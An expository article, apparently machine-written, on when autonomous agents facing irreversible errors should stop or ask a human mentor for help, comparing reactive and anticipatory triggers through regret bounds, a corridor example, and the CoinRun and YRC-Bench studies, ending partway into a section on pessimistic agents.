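# When an uncertain agent should stop or ask for help: on meeting an unfamiliar state, or before its plan leads there

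## The choice between stopping now and stopping earlier

An autonomous agent, such as a delivery robot or a program that manages files on a server, can make mistakes that it cannot undo. A common safeguard is to have it stop or call a human when it may be unable to handle a situation. The designer must decide what triggers this. A *reactive trigger* stops the agent or calls for help when its present state is unfamiliar. An *anticipatory trigger* does so because of where the agent's plan or proposed action is likely to lead. Reactive triggers are simpler because they use only the present state, while anticipatory triggers depend on a forecast that can be wrong.

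The choice matters most for *irreversible errors*, whose losses no later behaviour can recover. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a self-driving car, which cannot make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. The paper calls the supervisor who guides the agent on request a *mentor*. Here the term covers any human or trusted policy that shows an action or takes control when asked, and *handover* means the transfer of control.

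### Agents, policies and value

Much of the research on these triggers grows out of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to make decisions by interacting with an environment. At each step, in the standard account that *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) gives, the agent observes a *state* (a description of its situation) and selects an *action*. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the *reward*. A *policy* is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. The *value* of a policy $\pi$ from a state $s$ is the total reward that the agent can expect if it starts in $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on, with later rewards usually counting for less:

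$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots\right]$$

The *discount factor* $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much weight an agent gives to later outcomes. Osband and Van Roy (2016), in *Posterior Sampling for Reinforcement Learning Without Episodes*, note that a discounted problem behaves much like one that ends after roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a disaster twenty steps away counts for 12 per cent of its size in the present value; with $\gamma = 0.99$, it counts for 82 per cent. An alarm based on a discounted sum will therefore be weaker the further away the danger is.

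### Why trial and error cannot be enough

Reinforcement learners find out which actions are good by trying them, which works as long as they can recover from the bad ones. Leike's *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) illustrates this with Atari games. An agent that loses starts the same game again, so it has little incentive to be careful, but a robot that drives off a cliff may not get another try.

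The standard illustration is the "Heaven or Hell" problem in Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*. The agent has two actions, and its first choice is irreversible. One action leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other to a reward of 0. There are two possible worlds, which differ only in which action is the good one, and the agent can't observe which world it is in before its first move. An agent that knew its world would collect the full reward, but without that knowledge, any fixed first choice earns nothing in one of the two worlds.

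Osband and Van Roy measure the loss as *regret*, the gap between what the best policy would have earned and what the agent earned. They show that if the two worlds are equally likely, the expected regret over $T$ steps is at least $T/2$ for any algorithm, even if the agent knows everything about the problem except which action is which. Cleverer exploration does not help, because the only informative experiment may be fatal. Keeping to familiar actions does not solve the problem in general either. As Plaut and colleagues observe, an untried action might lead to paradise or to disaster, so the agent can neither neglect it nor risk it.

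Some theory avoids this problem by asking less of the agent. Under *asymptotic optimality*, the agent only has to end up acting as well as possible from whatever situation it is then in. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) point out in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that an agent in a trap passes this test, because no policy does better from inside the trap. They also prove that if an agent has the strong form of this guarantee in every computable environment, and its actual environment never offers permanent near-maximal reward, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes inaccessible to the agent. So either the agent is destroyed or it loses the capacity to bring about its own destruction, which for an advanced agent in the real world would be a severe loss of ability. The result holds because such an agent must keep trying everything,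 and an event with at least some fixed chance of happening on each of infinitely many attempts will eventually happen.

The theorem concerns agents with a very broad guarantee, so it does not predict what a particular warehouse robot will do. It does show that exploration alone, however extensive, is not enough to make an agent safe. The agent also needs an environment in which every mistake is recoverable, prior knowledge of what is dangerous, or a mentor. In Heaven or Hell, one answer from a knowledgeable mentor is enough for the agent to choose correctly. Under further assumptions, an agent can do nearly as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often.

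### Ignorance and chance

A mentor's time is limited, so the agent needs a signal for when to ask. The usual candidate is uncertainty, which has two kinds. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of knowledge, and *aleatoric uncertainty* comes from chance in the world. Hüllermeier and Waegeman, in *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019), call the first reducible and the second irreducible. O'Donoghue's *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds* (2018) illustrates the difference with a biased coin. More tosses improve the estimate of how often the coin lands heads, but the next toss is still just as random.

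Asking a mentor about a coin toss does not help if the mentor cannot predict it either. This suggests that an agent should ask for help only when its uncertainty is epistemic (due to missing knowledge), not aleatoric (due to chance). *When to ASK* (2026), in which a navigating agent consults a language model whenever its uncertainty passes a threshold, treats both kinds as grounds for asking, because outside knowledge may break a tie between several valid paths. The two kinds are also hard to tell apart in practice. *Position: Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (Kirchhof et al., 2025) reports that estimators meant for aleatoric uncertainty detect unfamiliar inputs about as well as those meant for epistemic uncertainty.

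Epistemic uncertainty is also "reducible" only in a qualified sense, since more data reduces it only if the data come from a region that is informative about the prediction. In *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, Young (2026) gives an example in which all the training data come from one region and the prediction concerns another. The training labels are coin flips that carry no information about the second region, so the learner remains exactly as uncertain about it however much of this data it collects. One observation from the second region would remove that uncertainty entirely.

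Many systems measure a state's *novelty*, or how far it lies from the states in the training data, instead of measuring epistemic uncertainty directly. They measure novelty at that state alone. Researchers call inputs unlike the training data *out-of-distribution*.

### The two rules

Both triggers are threshold rules. At time $t$, in state $s_t$ and with a proposed action $a_t$, the agent stops or asks for help if

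- reactive trigger: $\text{novelty}(s_t) > \delta$
- anticipatory trigger: $F(s_t, a_t) > \beta$

where $F$ is some quantity computed over the states that may follow. It could be the chance of failure, or the amount of unfamiliar territory ahead. The thresholds $\delta$ and $\beta$ are the designer's to set.

The algorithm of Plaut and colleagues has a reactive trigger. It asks for help if the present state is too far from the nearest earlier state in which the mentor showed the action that the agent now proposes. *ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses both rules on robots that learn from human demonstrations. It trains several policies on different resamplings of the demonstrations and measures a state's novelty by how much the policies' outputs disagree. It also learns to estimate the discounted probability that the robot will reach its goal if it takes the proposed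 action and then carries on alone. Risk is one minus that estimate, and the human takes over if either novelty or risk exceeds its threshold.

In *ReAP*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2026) also use both the present and the predicted future. Their robot monitor computes one score from the current camera images and another from a prediction of the scene after the next few actions. It raises an alarm when either score crosses its own threshold. The score for the present measures similarity to past failures, not novelty. They argue that a robot's situation can look normal when its next action is about to ruin the task, and that different actions from the same state can lead to recovery or to further trouble. A rule that uses only the current state cannot distinguish between those actions.

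A learned forecast is least reliable for unfamiliar states, which are the ones an agent most needs to foresee if it is to stop before reaching them. Hoque and colleagues trust their risk estimate only near the states on which they trained it, and in a novel state their agent hands over control whatever the estimate.

### A corridor with a one-way door

A small example with seven cells in a row, numbered 0 to 6, shows the differences. The agent starts in cell 0 and plans to walk to cell 6, one cell per step. A one-way door between cells 3 and 4 locks behind whoever passes through. Up to cell 3, the agent can go forward, go back or stand still. Beyond the door, the agent and any mentor who takes over can only go forward. The agent knows cells 0 to 4 well from training, but cells 5 and 6 are unfamiliar. In the basic version, cell 6 destroys the agent.

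A reactive trigger correctly detects that cell 5 is unfamiliar, but by then the agent is behind the locked door and the mentor who answers can't help. The *point of no return*, the last state from which the agent can still avoid the bad outcome, was cell 3. If cells 0 to 4 are all equally familiar, lowering the threshold $\delta$ either changes nothing or sets off the alarm in every cell. Forecasting one step ahead moves the alarm only to cell 4, so the agent has to look at least two steps ahead to detect the unfamiliar cell from cell 3.

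Three variants change one feature or two:

- **Side exit.** Cell 3 has a second way out, which leads to a familiar goal, and the agent plans to take it.
- **Harmless unknown.** Cells 5 and 6 are still unfamiliar, but nothing bad happens there and cell 6 is the goal.
- **Familiar danger.** The agent plans to take the side exit, but cell 2, which it knows well, has a narrow ledge from which it is about to fall.

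The table compares the reactive trigger with two anticipatory triggers that both look far enough ahead. One checks the agent's plan for novelty, and the other uses an accurate estimate of the chance of failure.

| Version | Reactive: novelty now | Anticipatory: novelty along the plan | Anticipatory: chance of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | Fires at cell 5, too late | Fires by cell 3, in time | Fires by cell 3, in time |
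| Side exit | Silent, rightly | Silent, rightly | Silent, rightly |
| Harmless unknown | Fires at cell 5, needlessly | Fires by cell 3, needlessly | Silent, rightly |
| Familiar danger | Silent, wrongly | Silent, wrongly | Fires before the ledge, in time |

An agent can stop or ask for help too late, raise a needless alarm, or fail to raise one in familiar danger. Looking ahead fixes only the first of these faults. In the harmless corridor, it can even make a needless alarm more harmful. An agent with the reactive trigger wastes a mentor's time at cell 5 but still reaches its goal, whereas an agent that turns back at cell 3 doesn't reach its goal and never learns that the far cells were safe. This is a small example of Young's two-region case, if the near cells provide no evidence about the far ones. The agent could walk through cells 0 to 4 any number of times without learning whether the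 far cells are safe, but it could find out from one visit to cell 5 or 6.

The last column looks best because the table assumes an accurate estimate. The agent has no data for estimating cells 5 and 6, so in practice the trigger may fire needlessly or fail to fire when it should. Another difficulty is deciding which future states to check. A trigger that checks every cell within reach, instead of only those on the plan, would fire at cell 3 even though the agent was about to leave safely by the side exit.

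Both mismatches between novelty and danger occur in real systems. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) studies runway detection in images taken during landing, and notes that a model may handle some unfamiliar images correctly and fail on some familiar ones. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) found that ranking monitors by how well they detect unfamiliar inputs does not identify the one that best detects errors. The narrow ledge resembles what Hoque and colleagues call bottlenecks, such as bringing a spoon close to a person's mouth. The robot may have seen the situation many times, but it has little room for error.

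### False alarms, missed alarms and lead time

A *false alarm* is a stop or a request for help when the agent would have done well alone. A *missed alarm* is a failure that no alarm came early enough to prevent, so an alarm after the point of no return counts as missed. Dario and colleagues measure the corresponding rates for a monitor that accepts or rejects single images. *Availability cost* is the share of safe images that the monitor rejects, and *residual hazard* is the share of dangerous images that it accepts.

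*Lead time* is the time between the alarm and the point of no return. In the basic corridor, an alarm at cell 1 has a lead time of two steps, an alarm at cell 3 has a lead time of zero, and the reactive alarm at cell 5 has a lead time of minus two. Engineers often measure lead time to the failure itself, as *A Transferable Autologistic Model for Predicting Rare Failures in Heterogeneous Equipment* (2026) does for machines that need maintenance. By that definition, the alarm at cell 5 would count as a success with one step of warning, even though it would come too late to prevent the failure.

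The lead time needed depends on the response. *Horizon-Aware Early Event Prediction for Tokamak Disruption Alarms* (Koshizuka and Yaguchi, 2026) studies fusion devices in which a sudden disruption of the plasma can put severe loads on the machine. Triggering the system that reduces the disruption's impact requires little warning, while avoiding the disruption by a controlled ramp-down requires substantially more. The paper therefore sets a deadline of 40 milliseconds before the disruption and judges predictions only on what was available by then. Likewise, if the agent in the corridor needs two steps to stop, an alarm at cell 3 is already late.

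Making a trigger more sensitive does not reliably add useful lead time. *PaSBench-Video* (2026), which tests whether AI models warn of dangers in streaming video, classifies first warnings on 481 risky clips as missed, too early or valid. The more sensitive models missed fewer dangers, but they gave more warnings that were too early, before the risk was visible, rather than more valid ones.

False alarms are also hard to count, because once the agent has stopped, nobody sees what it would have done. Liu and colleagues avoid this problem in their offline tests by scoring the monitor on robot runs they already know to have succeeded or failed.

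## Asking when the current state is unfamiliar

In the basic corridor, the reactive trigger fired at cell 5, two steps too late. The agent had walked through cells 0 to 4 many times, so nothing about the one-way door seemed new. Plaut and colleagues define familiarity more strictly, requiring the mentor to have shown the proposed action in a nearby state. Under this rule and some further assumptions, they prove that an agent without forecasting can perform nearly as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often. To their knowledge, no one had proved this before for an environment with infinitely many states and no resets.

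### An agent that nobody resets

The agent in the model acts for $T$ steps in one continuous run. Some states may be unreachable from others, so the agent may be unable to undo a mistake. Each state is a point in $n$-dimensional space. The model allows infinitely many states because a real agent will probably never see exactly the same state twice. At every step the agent observes its state and may ask the mentor, who shows the action they would take. The agent never sees a reward, so the mentor's answers are its only feedback.

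Regret here is the gap between the agent and the mentor, who may be far from perfect:

$$\text{Regret}(T) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t^m, a_t^m) - \sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

The superscript $m$ marks the states and actions of a mentor who starts in the same place and acts alone. The definition is strict because it compares two separate runs. If the mentor goes to Heaven and the agent to Hell, the agent's regret is $T-1$. A definition that compared the two only in the states the agent reaches would not count this loss, and neither does asymptotic optimality.

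Plaut and colleagues require both regret and the number of queries to grow more slowly than $T$. An agent could easily meet the first requirement alone by always asking, or the second alone by never asking. The guarantee depends on the quality of the mentor, because regret is measured against what the mentor would do. An agent that drives off the cliff incurs no regret if the mentor would have done the same.

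### Borrowing advice from a similar state

An agent that never sees the same state twice can use old advice only if that advice carries over to similar states. Plaut and colleagues call this assumption *local generalization*. Let $\mu(s,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ avoids catastrophe, and let $\pi^m$ be the mentor's policy. The assumption is that some constant $L$ exists such that, for any two states $s$ and $s'$,

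$$\left|\mu(s, \pi^m(s)) - \mu(s, \pi^m(s'))\right| \le L\,\lVert s - s' \rVert$$

Both terms on the left are for an agent acting in $s$. In the first, it does what the mentor would do in $s$, and in the second, what the mentor would do in $s'$. The assumption limits the harm from this substitution according to how far apart the two states are.

In their example, spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer, so advice about one should be nearly right for the other. If $L$ were 0.2 per millimetre, using the advice for one spot on the other would raise the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.02. If the risk instead jumped at exactly 3 mm, Plaut and colleagues argue, size in millimetres would be a poor encoding of the situation, and a better encoding would place the two spots far apart. The agent needs only a procedure that returns the distance to the nearest relevant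 earlier state, and does not have to know this encoding or the value of $L$.

The reply is mathematically valid, but it makes the assumption hard to test, because one can blame any failure on the encoding.

The full problem needs a second version of the assumption, about where actions lead. If the agent in $s$ takes the action that the mentor would take in the nearby state $s'$, the probabilities of the next states must be close to those that the mentor's own action in $s$ would produce. The agent doesn't predict the next state, but under this assumption, reusing advice from $s'$ leads to roughly the same states as asking the mentor in $s$.

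### The algorithm

In one version, the agent has a set of candidate policies, each with a weight, and a store of the mentor's past answers, which starts empty.

1. The agent observes its state $s_t$.
2. The candidate policies vote on an action according to their weights, and the agent draws a proposed action from the result.
3. The agent searches its store for states in which the mentor showed that same action, and finds the distance to the nearest one. If there is none, the distance counts as infinite.
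4. If the distance exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon$, the agent asks the mentor, takes the mentor's action, and stores the state with the answer.
5. Otherwise the agent takes the proposed action.
6. Whatever happened in steps 4 and 5, with probability $k/T$ the agent also uses the mentor's action in this state as a check. It cuts the weight of every candidate policy that would have acted differently to about 37 per cent of its former value, and then rescales all the weights.

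Steps 3 and 4 are the reactive trigger. The checks in step 6 happen at random, whether or not the state is familiar. In a familiar state, the answer to a check only improves later proposals and doesn't change what the agent does at that moment. So the guarantee holds for a reactive trigger combined with random checks, and would not follow from the trigger alone.

The corridor shows the effect of the stricter idea of familiarity. Suppose that $\varepsilon$ is less than the width of a cell, and that the mentor would walk forward in cells 0, 1 and 2 but turn back at cell 3. When the agent first reaches cell 3 under this rule, the vote favours going forward, as the mentor did in the earlier cells. But none of those cells is within $\varepsilon$ of cell 3, so the agent asks, and the mentor turns it round in front of the door. Earlier visits to cell 3 make no difference. If $\varepsilon$ were slightly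 larger than a cell, the agent would use the mentor's advice from cell 2 and walk through the door.

### Three reductions

Plaut and colleagues prove their theorem by a chain of *reductions*, each showing that an algorithm that succeeds at one problem can be used on a harder one, sometimes with changes. The chain starts from an ordinary prediction problem in which no mistake is fatal.

In that first problem, a learner predicts the mentor's action at every step and then sees the right answer. In the first reduction, the learner sees the answer only with probability $k/T$ at each step, and learns only from the steps where it does. Because these steps are chosen at random, they are a fair sample of all steps. If the learner makes at most $R(k)$ mistakes on $k$ of them, it can expect to make at most $\frac{T}{k}R(k)$ in the whole run.

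The second reduction brings in catastrophe and adds the distance test. An agent with this test can do worse than the mentor only if two things happen together: the vote produces an action that the mentor would not take, and a stored answer nearby lets that action through. The first reduction limits how often the vote is wrong. Local generalization limits the added risk each time to $L\varepsilon$. Multiplying the two gives

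$$\text{total added risk} \;\le\; L\,\varepsilon \times \text{expected number of wrong proposals}$$

For a one-dimensional state space and a million steps, the settings in the theorem are $k \approx 32{,}000$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$. If we leave out constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 32 wrong proposals. Each adds 0.001 to the chance of catastrophe, for a total of about 0.03.

The total has to shrink towards zero as $T$ grows, which is much harder to achieve than the usual requirement that the average shrink towards zero. An agent that runs a 0.1 per cent risk of catastrophe at each step has a 37 per cent chance of surviving a thousand steps. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) had set up this objective earlier in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, where the agent maximises the product of its survival chances at each step. Their agent is guaranteed to avoid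 catastrophe nearly as well as its mentor, but the guarantee does not cover any other kind of reward.

The third reduction extends the guarantee to reward without changing the algorithm. In any single environment, an agent can stay safe without earning high reward, since it might survive by doing nothing useful. But the guarantee from the second reduction holds simultaneously for every definition of catastrophe that satisfies local generalization, because the agent never observes whether it is doing well and so cannot adapt its behaviour to the definition. Plaut and colleagues therefore choose a "catastrophe" that measures how far the agent's likely states drift from the mentor's. To avoid this catastrophe too, the agent must spend its time in nearly the same states as the mentor.

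They then split regret into the part that comes from being in worse states than the mentor and the part that comes from choosing worse actions in the states the agent reaches. The sum of the two is at most $T+1$ times the total added risk. In the one-dimensional example, with a drift of about 0.03, the agent could lose up to 0.03 of the reward at each of a million steps, or about 32,000 in all.

The final theorem gives these bounds:

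$$\text{Regret} \in O\!\left(L\,T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\left(d\log T + \tfrac{1}{\sigma}\right)\right)$$

$$\text{Queries} \in O\!\left(T^{\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}}\left(d + \tfrac{1}{\sigma} + \mathbb{E}[D^n]\right)\right)$$

$D$ is the largest distance between any two states the agent visits, $d$ measures how rich the set of candidate policies is, and $\sigma$ measures how unpredictable the next state is. Both exponents are below 1, so the regret per step and the share of steps on which the agent makes a query go to zero as the run gets longer.

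### Why reacting can be enough

A mentor who turns back at cell 3 does so because of what lies beyond the door. An agent that copies this action benefits from the mentor's foresight without having any of its own. The agent asks before it acts in an unfamiliar state, so the mentor makes the choice at any new point of no return. Because the agent has always followed either new advice or advice borrowed from a similar state, it is unlikely to be behind a locked door that the mentor would have avoided. The agent could reach the late alarm at cell 5 only by taking an earlier step that the mentor never approved.

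This argument requires a lot of the mentor, who must answer at once for as long as the agent runs and must recognise danger from the agent's current state. The agent must also be able to wait safely for the answer, which a fast-moving car cannot do before each decision.

It also depends on two mathematical assumptions, and neither is enough alone. Local generalization limits the damage from each wrong proposal. Plaut and colleagues report that avoiding catastrophe is impossible without it, even when the mentor's policy comes from a simple set and the next state is suitably random. The other assumption, that the mentor's policy is learnable, limits the number of wrong proposals. Plaut, Zhu and Russell prove that if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated, any agent whose rate of asking falls to zero has arbitrarily high regret in the worst case. This is true even when local generalization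 holds and the mentor could avoid catastrophe with certainty. An agent in this setting either needs constant supervision or is almost sure to fail.

There are two ways to be "learnable" here, and in both the agent knows in advance a set of policies that contains the mentor's. The first requires this set to have finite *VC dimension*, which for two actions is the largest number of states to which policies in the set can assign the actions in every possible combination. It also requires the next state to be *smooth*, which means that no small region of the state space can be too likely. If $\sigma = 0.1$, for example, a region that makes up 1 per cent of the space under a fixed baseline distribution can contain the next state with a probability of at most 10 per cent. The second drops smoothness but requires finite *Littlestone dimension*, a stricter measure of richness for cases in which an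 adversary may pick every state.

These conditions exclude some very simple cases. Plaut, Zhu and Russell point out that threshold rules on an interval have infinite Littlestone dimension. One such rule is "brake if the gap is below some number of metres". An agent that has to learn that number would need the smoothness condition, which usually fails for a machine whose next state follows exactly from its action.

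### What each dimension costs

The exponent $\frac{2n+1}{2n+2}$ is less than 1 for every $n$, but it quickly approaches 1 as $n$ grows. The table omits constants and logarithms. The same power of $T$ bounds both regret and the number of queries, so each number in the third column applies to both.

| Dimensions $n$ | Exponent | Bound for a million steps | Run length at which the bound is a tenth of the steps |
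|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3/4 | 32,000 | $10^{4}$ |
| 2 | 5/6 | 100,000 | $10^{6}$ |
| 10 | 21/22 | 534,000 | $10^{22}$ |
| 100 | 201/202 | 934,000 | $10^{202}$ |

The agent needs stored answers close to any state it may reach. On a line of length 1, a thousand answers can be spaced 0.001 apart. The same spacing in a ten-dimensional cube with sides of length 1 would require $10^{30}$ answers. The theorem therefore allows a much looser threshold in ten dimensions, about 0.28 instead of 0.001, so the agent reuses answers from much less similar states.

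These figures understate the theorem's regret bound. Including the factor $\log T$ alone, which is about 14 for a million steps, would push the bound for ten dimensions above a million. No agent could lose that much in a million steps, since rewards lie between 0 and 1. A colour image of 64 by 64 pixels has 12,288 dimensions if each colour value counts as one, and the bound for a million steps would then be over 999,000 even without the logarithm.

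These are upper limits, and an agent may do much better in an environment with a simple structure. Plaut and colleagues call their bounds "only barely sublinear" for large $n$ and do not consider the algorithm ready for practical use. They suggest giving the agent recorded data at the start, so that it would not have to cover the whole space with its own queries.

### Worlds with finitely many states

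The exponential growth comes from having to measure similarity between states. Two earlier results avoid it by assuming a finite number of states, so an agent with enough time can ask about every one.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives the agent a finite list of hypotheses, each describing how the environment works and how the mentor behaves. At the start of each interval, the agent draws a hypothesis according to its current beliefs and starts following the best policy for it. Before each action, the agent checks every hypothesis it has not ruled out. If the mentor would never take that action under at least one of them, the agent delegates the choice and watches what the mentor does.

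The check works because Kosoy assumes that the mentor never takes an action that destroys long-run value and takes an optimal action with at least some small probability. So if the mentor might take an action under every remaining hypothesis, that action is safe whichever hypothesis is true. In Heaven or Hell, the two hypotheses imply different first moves, so the agent delegates once, and the mentor's choice rules out one of the hypotheses.

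Unlike a distance test, this method lets the agent act alone in a state it has never visited, provided its hypotheses agree about the action. It also lets the agent outperform its mentor, because the agent copies only the mentor's judgement of what is safe and works out for itself what is best. The agent needs this ability to do well, since a mentor who acts almost at random in a world without traps would meet Kosoy's conditions, and an agent that always delegated to such a mentor would do badly. Pessimistic Bayesian agents also carry a set of hypotheses, but they use the set to judge how bad the future might be.

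Kosoy discounts rewards, so $1/(1-\gamma)$ takes the place of the number of steps. Regret grows as $(1-\gamma)^{-3/4}$ and the number of delegations as $(1-\gamma)^{-1/4}$. For an effective horizon of a million steps, this gives a regret of about 32,000, the same as for Plaut and colleagues in one dimension, but only about 32 delegations. These figures leave out constants, which matter a great deal here too. Both bounds also grow roughly as $N^{3/2}$, where $N$ is the number of hypotheses, and for 100 hypotheses that factor is 1,000. The agent must also track the probability of each hypothesis, which is practical only when there are few of them.

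*Active Roll-outs in MDP with Irreversible Dynamics* (Maillard and colleagues, 2019) uses a different kind of help. The learner names a policy and requests a *roll-out*, a record of what happens when that policy runs from the current state. The roll-out therefore gives the learner information about later states that it does not predict itself. In a large class of environments with traps, the learner's regret over $T$ steps grows as $\sqrt{T}$ and the number of roll-out steps as $\log T$. Ignoring constants, a million steps would give a regret of about 1,000 and about 14 roll-out steps. The bounds also depend on a quantity that roughly captures how bad an irreversible action can be, so they are strongest where mistakes are least serious. Plaut, Zhu and Russell note that this quantity can make both regret and requests grow in proportion to $T$ in the worst case.

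### A coin in the wrong place

All of this theory assumes that the agent can tell when a state is unfamiliar. Plaut and colleagues say that their algorithm in effect needs a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested real detectors in CoinRun, a video game in which the player runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin.

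The coin was always at the far right during training but could be anywhere during testing. Agents trained this way typically learn to run to the right and ignore the coin. This failure is known as *goal misgeneralization*, in which an agent learns a goal that matches the intended one in training but not in testing. Trinh and colleagues let such an agent ask for help from a second agent trained on the test levels. They ran each method on 1,000 levels. An attempt earned 10 points if the agent reached the coin and none if it hit a monster or ran out of time. They compared the methods when each asked for help on the same percentage of time steps.

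They first tried five scores computed from the agent's preferences among its possible actions:

- the probability of the most likely action
- the probability of the action that the agent actually drew
- the raw network output, before conversion to a probability, for the most likely action
- the same output for the action drawn
- the entropy of the whole distribution, which is high when the agent has no clear favourite

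For each score, they set thresholds from the values seen in training. For example, the agent might ask when it was less sure than in 80 per cent of its training steps. The agent got more coins with any of the five scores than when it never asked, and there was no significant difference between the scores.

The agent usually asked for help too late. It mostly asked at the far right wall, where the coin had been during training, and rarely when it reached the coin itself. It behaved normally as it passed the coin and became uncertain only when the expected reward failed to appear. In CoinRun, it may still have time to go back. If it had dropped off a one-way ledge after the coin, it would have asked when it could no longer get back.

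Trinh and colleagues then tried to measure how unfamiliar the observation itself was. They used Deep SVDD, a method that trains a network to map normal inputs close to one central point and uses distance from that point as an anomaly score. This method did clearly better than the action scores when given the agent's internal representation of the image, but only slightly better when given the raw image.

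An agent that asked for help at random did significantly better than agents that used the five action scores, and about as well as those that used Deep SVDD. Trinh and colleagues suspect that random asking works because it spreads help over the whole level, including the early part, when the coin is still ahead. The better version of Deep SVDD also asked throughout the level, but they found no link between its requests and a coin appearing in the middle.

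This does not make random asking a good safeguard against irreversible errors. In CoinRun the helper knows where to go, so its advice is useful at many steps. If a task has a single fatal step, an agent that asks on a random 10 per cent of steps gets help at that step one time in ten.

### What the network had not learned

To find out how much better a rule for asking could be, Trinh and colleagues trained policies, called *skylines*, to decide at each step whether the original agent or the expert should act. They trained these policies on the test levels themselves, which a designer normally couldn't do, so the skylines show what is possible and are not a practical method. The skylines did far better than every other rule, and even better than the expert acting alone.

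The skyline that received the raw image asked for help, on average, on 11.4 per cent of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The other skyline received only the original agent's internal representation, and asked on 6.1 per cent of steps with the coin present and 13.4 per cent with it absent. It had learned to ask near ledges instead, which was a good strategy for a policy that could not locate the coin, because many of the levels had a coin on a ledge.

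Trinh and colleagues conclude that the agent's network does not represent the coin at all. In training, the agent could earn the reward just by running to the right, so the network didn't have to track the coin separately. A detector that uses this representation can't register that the coin has moved.

Two situations that differ only in the coin's position can call for different actions, such as a jump in one and a step to the side in the other, yet the network represents them almost identically. The distance between these representations is close to zero, so no reasonable value of $L$ satisfies local generalization. The coin is visible in the raw image, but it takes up few pixels, and a change of background can easily produce a larger distance than a change in the coin's position. Plaut and colleagues allow for any encoding in which similar states call for similar actions, but a network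 that has learned only what its reward required may not provide one.

### Nineteen environments

CoinRun tests only one kind of surprise in one game. In *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison on a benchmark called YRC-Bench ("Yield and Request Control"). They trained and tested more than 2,600 policies, using 23 methods in 19 environments: three grid mazes, eleven video games and five tasks for a simulated robot arm. As before, the agent had mastered its training tasks and then faced different ones. It could give control to an expert at any step and take it back later, but it never interacted with the expert during training. The published version, *YRC-Bench* (Danesh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025), keeps this restriction.

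The score was the task reward minus a penalty for each step the expert controlled. Since the appropriate penalty varies by application, Danesh and colleagues repeated the tests with several penalties and combined the results into one number. At the highest penalty, leaving every step to the expert scored about zero.

They also needed to choose thresholds without access to the test tasks, so they trained a weaker version of the agent on only a few tasks. In a simulated test, this weaker version acted as the agent and the real agent acted as the expert. They then used the thresholds that did well in the simulation for the real test.

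No method was best overall, and none came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments. Asking at random, with a probability chosen in the rehearsal, again beat more elaborate methods in several environments. Scores computed from the agent's action preferences did significantly better than Deep SVDD in 10 of the 19, so Deep SVDD's advantage in the CoinRun study did not carry over to a wider range of tasks.

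To set an upper limit on performance, Danesh and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a policy for when to ask, using the test tasks themselves with the expert present. The practical methods often performed much worse. Choosing their thresholds on the test tasks instead of in the rehearsal helped little in most environments, although CoinRun was one of the exceptions. Taking candidate policies from the upper-limit method, but still choosing among them in the rehearsal, produced large gains in 10 of the 19 environments. Danesh and colleagues attribute the shortfall to the narrow range of rules that the practical methods consider, most of which compare a single score with a threshold.

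The upper-limit policy also uses only present information, which can be the current observation, the agent's internal state or both. Its advantage over a novelty score is that it has learned which situations end badly without help. In 15 of the 19 environments, the policy did better when its input included the raw observation than when it had only the agent's internal state. This fits the explanation Trinh and colleagues gave for CoinRun.

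The benchmark has limits that matter for irreversible errors. It scores total reward, so a method that prevents one disaster can rank below another that collects many small gains. Danesh and colleagues also left out environments where they could not set up a convincing rehearsal. Their experts are programs that answer instantly for a fixed penalty.

Those experts are also generally competent, which a real mentor may not be. *When (and How) to Trust the Expert* (2026) varies the quality of the expert during training and compares ways of using the expert's advice, keeping the learning algorithm fixed. The tasks range from controlling four tanks with a nearly ideal expert to flying a simulated aircraft with a weak one, where a bad mistake ends the flight. One method estimates the long-run value of the expert's action and of the learner's own, then takes the action with the higher estimate. The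 paper labels the four-tank and aircraft tasks as prone to different failures, so a way of using advice that suits a strong expert may not suit a weak one.

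## Handing over when the plausible future is bad enough

Kosoy's agent delegates when at least one of its hypotheses implies that the mentor would never take the proposed action. An agent can also use its hypotheses to predict how badly everything that follows might go, and hand over control in advance when even its best plan looks bad enough.

### Planning for the worst plausible world

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed such an agent for environments that may contain traps and never repeat a state. The agent starts with a possibly infinite list of world models. Each model assigns a probability to the next observation and reward, based on everything that has happened so far. The agent updates each model's probability as evidence comes in.

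At every step, the agent keeps the most probable world models until together they cover more than a fraction $\beta$ of its belief. It scores each plan by its value in whichever of these worlds is worst for that plan, and follows the plan with the highest score:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_t^{\beta}} V_{\nu}^{\pi}$$

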